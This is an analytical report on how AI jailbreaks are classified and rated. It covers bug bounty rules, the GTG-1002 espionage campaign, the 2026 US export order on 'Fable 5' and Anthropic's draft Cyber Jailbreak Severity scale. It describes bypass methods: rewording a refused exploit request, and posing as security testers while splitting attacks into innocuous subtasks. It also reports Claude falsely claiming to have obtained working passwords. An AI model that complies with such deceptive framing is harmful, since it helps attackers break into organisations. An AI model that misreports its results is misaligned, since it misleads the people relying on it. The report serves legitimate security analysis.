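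Whether Pliny's posts show a jailbreak depends on the definition. They don't under the definition in the reply, because the answers gave no meaningful help. Under the later definition, they show at least a minor jailbreak if Fable 5 wrote any answer that its training should have made it refuse. The post of 30 June lists training the model to decline dangerous requests among Fable 5's defences, so getting past that training is a bypass. The change in definition also affects the finding by Amazon's researchers, which Anthropic described both as routine defensive work and as a jailbreak.

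The spokesperson may have used "true" to mean only "serious", since the reporter wanted to know whether the new model was dangerous, and SecurityWeek paraphrased most of the answer. But the narrower definition is poor for an investigation because it makes whether a safeguard failed depend on how much harm followed. If a filter misses a request for a working exploit and the model happens to write one that doesn't work, the attacker gains nothing, but the filter still needs repair.

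It is clearer to report which safeguard failed separately from how much the attacker gained. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July, does this by still counting a jailbreak with no capability gain as a jailbreak, but giving it the lowest rating.

### What bug bounties count as a flaw

Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws have to decide which reports the security team should handle, so their published rules show how they classify failures. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft use the same basic categories.

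| Company | Using features or data without permission | A jailbreak in the user's own chat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security Bug Bounty | Outside the public bounties, but private programmes pay for some kinds |
| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Unpaid report through the product itself |
| Microsoft | Copilot bounty | Unpaid report to the security team's portal, as "AI derived harm" |

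Any of the three developers would have treated the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview as a security report, but their public programmes would probably have paid nothing for Pliny's screenshots.

OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse that doesn't qualify as a security vulnerability. The table simplifies the division between this programme and the security one, since access control problems can fall under either. Ways to use features beyond one's permissions should be reported to the security programme, while ways to evade a ban or fake an account's trustworthiness belong in the safety programme. The two teams forward misdirected reports to each other. The safety programme also covers hidden instructions that hijack another person's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time.

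OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its 2024 bounty rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties, on the grounds that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its private programmes do accept the jailbreaks that worry it most. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the top prize of $25,000 required a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions without triggering moderation, so a winner had to defeat both the model's training and the filter. OpenAI has since made the programme permanent and doubled the prize to $50,000.

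Google launched its AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, which Google considers content problems. Google asks people to report these in the product, with details of the model and the context. The programme does pay for attacks that change a victim's account, leak private data, extract a model's parameters or switch on server features without authorisation. A single panel sets the rewards for both abuse and security reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

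Microsoft gives security vulnerabilities a severity rating but classes content problems only as in or out of scope. To decide scope, it considers how detailed the answer was and whether the information was already available. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the answer must contain information "not readily available publicly" to be in scope. Anthropic applied a similar test to Pliny's outputs, and OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that only produce what a search engine would easily find. Microsoft treats copying a confidential model through its answers, a form of distillation, as model theft, a security vulnerability that can receive its highest severity rating even though each answer may be harmless.

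Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $20,000 for a flaw in access control or authentication. Microsoft refers people who find a vulnerability in an OpenAI model to OpenAI, even though its own products use those models. Anyone reporting a problem must therefore work out whose safeguard failed to know where to report it.

These rules reflect what each company can fix and put a price on, so they are a poor guide to which failures cause the most trouble. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that vendors and researchers both concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most reported incidents involve content safety. Only 16% of the vendors specified which AI issues they would accept. Another 44% didn't mention AI in their policies, and 39% rejected AI reports or had no channel for them. Anthropic now accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks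 in Fable 5 through HackerOne, another bounty platform, so at least one large developer handles these reports much like reports of software flaws.

### Hard cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that is hard to attribute to the failure of one safeguard. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

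The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People made a few decisions, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation. Claude's output also included false claims, such as having obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

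Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the group probably had no right to use it. The report doesn't explain how the group got its accounts or how the filters scored individual requests. It says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. At its busiest, the operation sent several requests a second, faster than any human tester could.

Anthropic says the group used a false identity to get past Claude's extensive safety training. The failure was not only one of training, because Claude had no way to check the story or see the whole operation. A real penetration tester could have sent many of the same requests, and a model that refused them all would have been useless to that tester.

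The fixes Anthropic listed fit this reading. It banned the accounts, improved its cyber filters and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier, but it didn't mention retraining Claude to refuse more. With Fable 5 it went further and blocked exploit development for all users of the public model. Falsely claiming to be a tester should no longer help there, so a similar group would have to get past the filter, deceive the people who vet customers or steal a vetted customer's login.

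The table compares this operation with the Mythos Preview incident and two hypothetical cases.

| Case | Right to use this version? | Filters | Safety training | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider making ordinary requests (Mythos Preview, 2026) | No | Nothing to block | Nothing to refuse | Permission checks |
| Vetted user attacking a company with Mythos 5 | Yes, but not for this purpose | Off by design | Should refuse a blatant request | Vetting and log review |
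| Thief using a stolen Fable 5 account to defeat a filter | No | Failed | Failed if the model should have refused | Login checks and the filter |
| GTG-1002 posing as security testers (2025) | Probably not | Did not stop the operation in time | Deceived by a false identity | Detection across many requests |

Misuse by a vetted user is the easiest failure to misclassify. An outsider may mistake an attack planned with Mythos 5 for a jailbreak, even though there was no cyber filter to bypass. The model's training might have failed, but only if the request was recognisably criminal. If the request looked like the work Anthropic had approved the customer to do, the mistake was approving the customer or failing to notice what they did afterwards.

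In the case of the stolen account, developers need to fix both the login checks and the filter. Better login checks would keep out this thief, but any ordinary customer could still use the same jailbreak. Retraining the filter would stop the jailbreak, but the thief could still use the account and the owner would still be charged for it.

A model that oversteps its limits without any user asking it to is a different problem, a failure of alignment.

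### Can outsiders trust the diagnosis?

The main objection to this method is that the developer holds most of the evidence and writes the definitions. In June, Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because its argument for selling Fable 5 rested mainly on the filters. A filter bypass would have been much more embarrassing than a failure of the model's conversational refusals. The company may well have been right about Pliny, but readers of its reply had to trust its account of the logs.

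The espionage report raised the same difficulty. Within a day of its release, a column in SC Media pointed out that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from government agencies and victims, and analysis by independent researchers. Anthropic's report gave the company's own account of the evidence and did not name the victims.

Outside testing partly addresses the objection. AISI and others who tested Fable 5's safeguards chose their own requests and could observe the results directly, so they didn't depend on Anthropic's logs. Their work is good evidence of how well the filters generally work, but it can't show who wrote the answer in a particular screenshot. Much of what the public knows about the results also comes from Anthropic's summaries.

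Shared criteria would make it harder for a developer to change its definition to suit the case. Anthropic is drafting its severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Google sells competing models and Amazon reported a bypass of Fable 5, so both have some reason to object if the wording favours Anthropic. But all of these companies sell AI services and may share an interest in a lenient standard. Involving governments and independent researchers would therefore help more than adding another company.

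Developers also need an accurate diagnosis because a wrong one leads to the wrong repair. If Anthropic mistook a stolen login for a filter bypass, it would make the filter stricter, annoy its customers and leave the thief's access in place. This is a good reason to expect honest internal investigations, but a weaker reason to expect full disclosure, because a company can repair a filter without publicly admitting that it failed.

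People who report a jailbreak can make their claim easier to check by saving the complete API response, which includes the name of the model that produced it. They could have edited the saved response, so the developer still has to compare it with its own records. An independent auditor with access to those records could make the comparison without publishing anyone's conversations. The comparison would have to happen before the 30-day retention period ends.

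## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 in response to a reported bypass of its filters. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew the model from everyone for almost three weeks. The order also covered Mythos 5, the version without cyber filters that vetted partners used. Anthropic kept selling its other models.

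| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Goes on general sale | Goes to vetted partners |
| 12 June | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone |
| 26 June | Still suspended | Government approves its return to listed organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls end | Export controls end |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | In use again at a set of US organisations |

### From a phone call to a shutdown

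Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards in launch week and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

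Accounts of what happened on 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to the company who denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. Sacks and this source could both be right if Amodei offered to discuss a fix but would not take the model down in the meantime.

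The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. Fable 5 was offline, less than four days after its release.

### The order

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, reports that it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

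Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence to export something. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to foreign nationals of every country. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered, for example, a French engineer in California on a temporary visa, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff.

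It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but not the weights or source code, and the bureau has previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a user extract some of the technology from the answers. This reply looks weak, because the rules don't treat handing over a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code. A company made a similar argument against the order in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. Members of Congress had already asked Lutnick about the order in a letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), in which they called it a "significant new application of export control authorities".

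Anthropic said it suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its usual checks against customers in China indicate where someone is, not their citizenship. Only some users had gone through its photo ID check, and a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship either. Business customers were even harder to check, because one company's API key may serve employees of many nationalities whom Anthropic never deals with. Anthropic could perhaps have built a nationality check if it had been given months, but it had a few hours and faced the threat of prosecution, so it could be certain of complying only by switching the models off.

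### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon declined to discuss its contacts with the government, and most of what the public knows about its report comes from Anthropic and from security specialists who opposed the order. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Security teams use such code, called a proof of concept, to confirm that a flaw is real and check that a repair works, but it can also give an attacker a starting point. On 12 June, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and previously known.

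The bypass relied on the similarity between defensive and offensive security work. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that Fable 5 refused at first and complied once the researchers reworded the request.

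Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. It reports that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models.

The tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no uplift. Anyone could have got the same answers from another model, including one from a Chinese company that the order did not cover. Blocking the request would also have changed little, because fallback would have passed it to Opus 4.8, which could do both tasks.

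But the tests measured the uplift from those answers, and the technique might have unlocked more on harder tasks. Amazon's examples were too easy to show whether it would. Fable 5 did no better on them than Haiku 4.5, although the same weights without cyber filters had far outdone even Opus 4.8 at building Firefox exploits. The vulnerabilities were also already known, so some models' training data may have included them. A more informative test would have applied the technique to tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

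Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack, and that Amazon did not claim Fable 5 could find every security flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He described Amazon's report fairly. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so Fable 5 is less dangerous only as long as its filters and other safeguards hold, and the dispute was about how strong the filters were.

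Anthropic meant Fable 5 to block this behaviour and it did not, so the finding is a filter bypass, however harmless the result and regardless of how other models compare. On 12 June, Anthropic's representatives told officials that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' source. On 30 June, the company described it more accurately as a way of bypassing the safeguards, in a borderline case that fell within the filter's safety margin. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* likewise described the result as dual-use abilities that the model was not supposed to provide.

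### The government's case

Officials said little on the record in June. Sacks wrote that weekend that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved", and that it was up to Anthropic to act. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision more formally before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. The answers S&P Global reports include no findings from the evaluation.

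An unnamed official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Another said Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A senior official, also unnamed, told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. Verification would show that the technique worked, which Anthropic does not seem to have disputed, but would not by itself show that the results were dangerous.

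Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a much more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. If that were true, the comparison with weaker models would matter very little. But the account doesn't match Anthropic's or Moussouris's description of the report, and Axios says only that the five other companies called officials, not that they had found anything themselves.

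Officials still had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had relied on its new filters in deciding to put a Mythos-class model on general sale, and within days researchers at a partner company had bypassed one. Officials could not know that afternoon whether the same method would give access to something worse.

Other facts weaken this case. Anthropic had warned at launch that it expected some jailbreaks. According to a source close to the company, it had also told the government about the release date several times, and the government did not object. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. Officials could have asked for the comparison with other models before issuing the order, since it took little more than giving the same code to GPT-5.5. A week later, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" in its response to the order, according to Bloomberg Government's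 *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign telecoms company's access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti's single source also linked the order to suspected Chinese access. These concerns about who had access would explain why officials chose an export rule.

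### The security specialists' letter

On 14 June, Stamos and other security specialists published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking the government to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatories that evening. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reported more than 100 by the next day, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 on 16 June. The signatories included Moussouris, as well as the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a security researcher at Nvidia.

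The letter argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". It said that attackers would keep using whatever they had and that Chinese models were only months behind. It also asked for an open and scientific process for assessing AI risks in future. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against defensive security research with American models. He worried that developers who fear punishment might remove their models' ability to find flaws, which defenders rely on.

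The signatories know the work well, so their view that defenders routinely need proofs of concept deserves a lot of weight. Their judgement of this report deserves less, because many of them had probably not read it. Moussouris had read it and reached the same conclusion, but she did so at the request of Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer.

The letter called the Mythos models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which is right about the tasks in Amazon's report but too broad as a general claim. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test supports that. If the Mythos models were nothing special, defenders would also have lost little when the government took them away.

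### A standard of no jailbreaks

Citing press accounts, Herrera and Nolan report that officials were insisting on guardrails for Fable that nobody could bypass. Many security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no known technique fixes this. Anthropic argued similarly in its statement of 12 June that treating a narrow potential jailbreak as sufficient grounds for recalling a model would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

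If officials meant the demand literally, Anthropic was right. AISI has got past every system it tested, so probably no leading model would have met the standard, including those the government left on sale.

But Herrera and Nolan also describe a more modest demand, for Anthropic to fix this jailbreak or take the models down. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Developers can fix reported bypasses, as Anthropic soon did, so this demand would not have stopped new releases.

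A rule that a model must stay offline until each fix is ready would be much less practical. Suppose researchers report one narrow bypass a month and each repair takes 18 days, the time between the order and its withdrawal. The model would be available for only 12 days in 30. Businesses could not rely on it, even if none of the bypasses was dangerous. Such a rule needs a way to separate serious bypasses from trivial ones, and the two sides had not agreed on one in June.

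In the end the government did not insist on perfect safeguards. When it lifted the controls, Anthropic was still saying publicly that people would find more jailbreaks. OpenAI's experience also suggests that the government applied no absolute standard. *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI announced it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI later released the model even though AISI had kept finding universal jailbreaks in it, and these jailbreaks unblocked far more than the technique in Amazon's report.

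### The repair and the return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without agreement. Over the following two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

The filter blocks the technique as Amazon described it more than 99% of the time, but that rate doesn't show how well it stops variations. According to Anthropic, the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also flags more harmless coding requests, which confirms Moussouris's warning in June that no fix would leave the model as useful to defenders. Security improved only slightly, because blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could already do what the researchers had asked of Fable 5. However, the filter did block a technique that someone might have learned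 to extend.

Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's praise of both the old and the new safeguards, and it had good reason to quote CAISI favourably. If its account is correct, testers in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the filters in place when he issued the order. That doesn't make the order inconsistent, since a strong filter can still have a weakness. It would also help to know when the tests took place, because the order would be harder to defend if CAISI had reached its view of the old filters before 12 June than if it had tested them only afterwards.

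Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed under the controls. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk of the model reaching people who should not have it, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter let Anthropic supply the model without a licence to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

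On 30 June another letter removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's apps and API the next day and was to return to the cloud platforms later. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, it restored the model to some US organisations first and kept consulting the government about the rest. The first group operates and defends critical infrastructure, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

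### An access rule for a filter problem

After Amazon's researchers found a gap in a filter, the government responded with a rule based on nationality, which had little to do with the gap. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and the order as written left Americans free to do so. It also barred foreign defenders who had never tried to bypass anything. Americans were kept from using the bypass only because Anthropic couldn't apply the rule selectively and shut the model down for everyone.

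The order made even less sense for Mythos 5 as a response to a jailbreak. Glasswing partners were using that model with the cyber filters off, so they had none to bypass, and withdrawing the model did nothing to fix Fable 5's filters. If officials were worried about China reaching Mythos through a partner, restricting access was the right kind of measure, but a list of approved organisations would have been enough. The letter of 26 June created such a list. Anthropic could enforce it because it already knew who its Mythos customers were, while Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account in a supported country.

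A response aimed at the filter would have set Anthropic a deadline to block the technique, and perhaps required it to send more cyber requests to Opus 4.8 until the new filter was ready. People would have lost some of the model's help with security work, but everyone else could have kept using it. The nationality rule may have delayed the new filter, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 until 30 June.

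## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

When Amazon's researchers reported their bypass in June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to judge its severity. The question will come up again because people will keep finding jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof published that month by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers therefore have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments which ones justify stepping in.

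In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. The scale covers only hacking, so it can't rate a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

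### The four axes

A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause real-world harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public exploit code or weaker AI models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds an expert up, with severe consequences if misused |
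| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

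Capability gain depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists 20 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to find those two, so the score is lower.

The scale treats skill at hacking separately from skill at prompting. A jailbreak that takes weeks of expert prompting but produces an exploit few people could write scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A prompt that anyone can paste in but that produces only beginners' material scores low on capability gain and high on ease of weaponization.

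### From scores to a level

The reviewer scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the reviewer adds up the four scores, and the total gives an initial level.

Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it. Anthropic's draft says they might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak produced a single output dangerous enough to justify a higher level, such as one revealing a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak may also have no quick fix, or be much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one.

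*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two examples of Anthropic's severity ratings. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless example of SQL injection (an attack on a website's database), like those in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. If every point on any axis tripled it, for example, a jailbreak with a total of 5 would be nine times as serious as one with a total of 3. A zero for breadth only means that the technique works on one vulnerability, which may still be worth attacking. But a zero for capability gain means that the attacker gets nothing new, however many tasks the technique works on, so the scale needs a separate rule for that case.

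Adding the scores can hide an extreme one. A jailbreak that scores 4, the maximum, for capability gain and zero on everything else has a total of 4, as does one that scores 1 on every axis. Both start at the same level, although the first might give an attacker an expert-quality exploit for a hospital's network and the second only modest help. Reviewers can raise the level, which partly addresses this problem, but only if they notice it and are willing to act.

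Another approach is to grade a hijacked agent by its most serious action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) does this for AI agents that use tools, with a higher rating for some chains of actions. In tests, its scale showed that a defence that had stopped every attack by the usual count had still let an agent leak something it shouldn't have. Such a scale prevents a single extreme action from being hidden in a total. But it grades what an agent did in a particular run, so it doesn't show how many other attacks the same technique would make possible.

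A universal jailbreak scores zero on the discoverability axis if the researcher who finds it tells only the developer, but gets the full score if the researcher posts it on X. This is reasonable for deciding how urgently to act, since a secret technique is less likely to reach criminals. But it means that a universal jailbreak could fall short of "critical" only because few people know about it. Anthropic's statement in its system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak therefore doesn't necessarily rule out a universal one.

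### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would be large, because an attacker could have broken into a huge number of systems before anyone knew what to fix.

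If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects that flaw. The same finding would have been a larger gain before scanners could detect it, when attackers had fewer other ways to find it.

The 2021 case also shows why reviewers need to be able to raise a level. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth because it works on a single vulnerability. It might also be hard to use and known to only one person. But an unknown critical flaw in widely used software is the kind of output that Anthropic lists as a reason for a higher level.

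### Scoring the Amazon finding

No official CJS score for the Amazon finding appears to be public, but the draft rule can be applied unofficially. Anthropic found that weaker models matched Fable 5 on everything in Amazon's report, so the capability gain is zero, which ends the scoring at CJS-0.

A one-point change in the capability gain score could add several points to the total. If a reviewer gave the finding 1 for capability gain because Fable 5 saved an attacker a little time, the other axes would count too. Breadth would be above zero because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Ease of weaponization might be high, since Fable 5 reportedly complied after the researchers reworded their request. Discoverability would probably be low while Amazon kept the details private.

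The score of zero is also based only on the answers in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the same rewording did not unlock abilities unique to Mythos 5. If a reviewer found that it did, the technique would score much higher.

It isn't clear whether reviewers can raise a level after scoring stops at zero, because the draft describes raising a level only after the scores are added. This could matter for a harmless-looking bypass that someone later combines with another.

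### Measuring against existing tools

The argument for measuring against existing tools is that it shows what fixing the jailbreak would achieve. If an attacker can get the same result from a free scanner, blocking it on Fable 5 won't stop the attack, and the stricter filter will hinder defenders. Some change in this baseline over time is also healthy. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an advanced ability today may become common defensive practice later.

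The drawback is that the least protected models set the baseline. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of the data company Scale AI, 2026) reports a test with 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. These figures measure only how often a model complies, and the open-weight model's answers may be less useful. But as open-weight models improve, more jailbreaks of the well-protected models will score zero even though nobody has fixed them.

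Reviewers also have to decide whether a rival model counts as an available tool if someone has to jailbreak it first. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 per model, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal can afford $300, so there is a case for counting what Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can do as already available. But then one company's weak safeguards would lower the severity rating of jailbreaks of every other company's models.

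Suppose five companies sell models that can all be jailbroken into writing the same exploit, which no other tool can write. Each company can correctly say that an attacker could get the exploit from the other four, so each jailbreak scores zero. Scoring the jailbreaks separately misses the benefit of fixing all five, which would leave the attacker with no tool that can write the exploit.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively over time. If one company stops blocking a task, the others have less reason to block it, and if they stop too, the first company can cite them to justify its decision.

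The CJS approach is still useful despite these objections, because developers need to know whether a repair will make a difference. But a falling score is poor evidence that the world has become safer. It would help to publish each score with its date, the tools used for comparison, and a separate rating of what the model did, regardless of the alternatives.

The bug bounty programme 0DIN already has a score closer to that second kind. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how much prohibited content they get a model to produce (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). Such a score doesn't fall when a competitor releases a new model, but it could be high even if the same information is in any library.

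### Who does the scoring?

Developers currently grade most jailbreaks of their own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that this gives developers a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Both authors have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models before release. They say that developers often dispute the severity of testers' findings, and that one company may dismiss a jailbreak that another would put in its top category.

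One argument for the CJS scale is that it gives outsiders published criteria to argue from. It also bans lowering a level, so a company can't calculate an embarrassing score and then reduce it. But a company that wants a low result can still give low scores on the individual axes. This is easiest with capability gain, because a zero on that axis alone guarantees a low result.

Others can check that score of zero if the developer names the tools it used for comparison. Anthropic named the models that reproduced the Amazon results, so anyone with the report could have repeated the test on Haiku 4.5. But few people had the report, and a developer can't publish the details of a dangerous jailbreak just to prove it scored the jailbreak fairly.

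Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off and the case would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they want a third party to do the grading. Independent grading would also protect developers from exaggerated claims, since a jailbreak rated critical gives researchers a better headline than one rated informational.

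### Comparison with software flaws

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams owns CVSS. According to the bug bounty company Intigriti, the current version (4.0) covers several dimensions, including exploitability and impact.

Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because the flaw is just as dangerous on an unpatched server today. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell now would score zero on CJS, which rates what the jailbroken model adds rather than the flaw itself. A security team used to CVSS could easily misread a CJS-0 as meaning that the flaw the model found is harmless.

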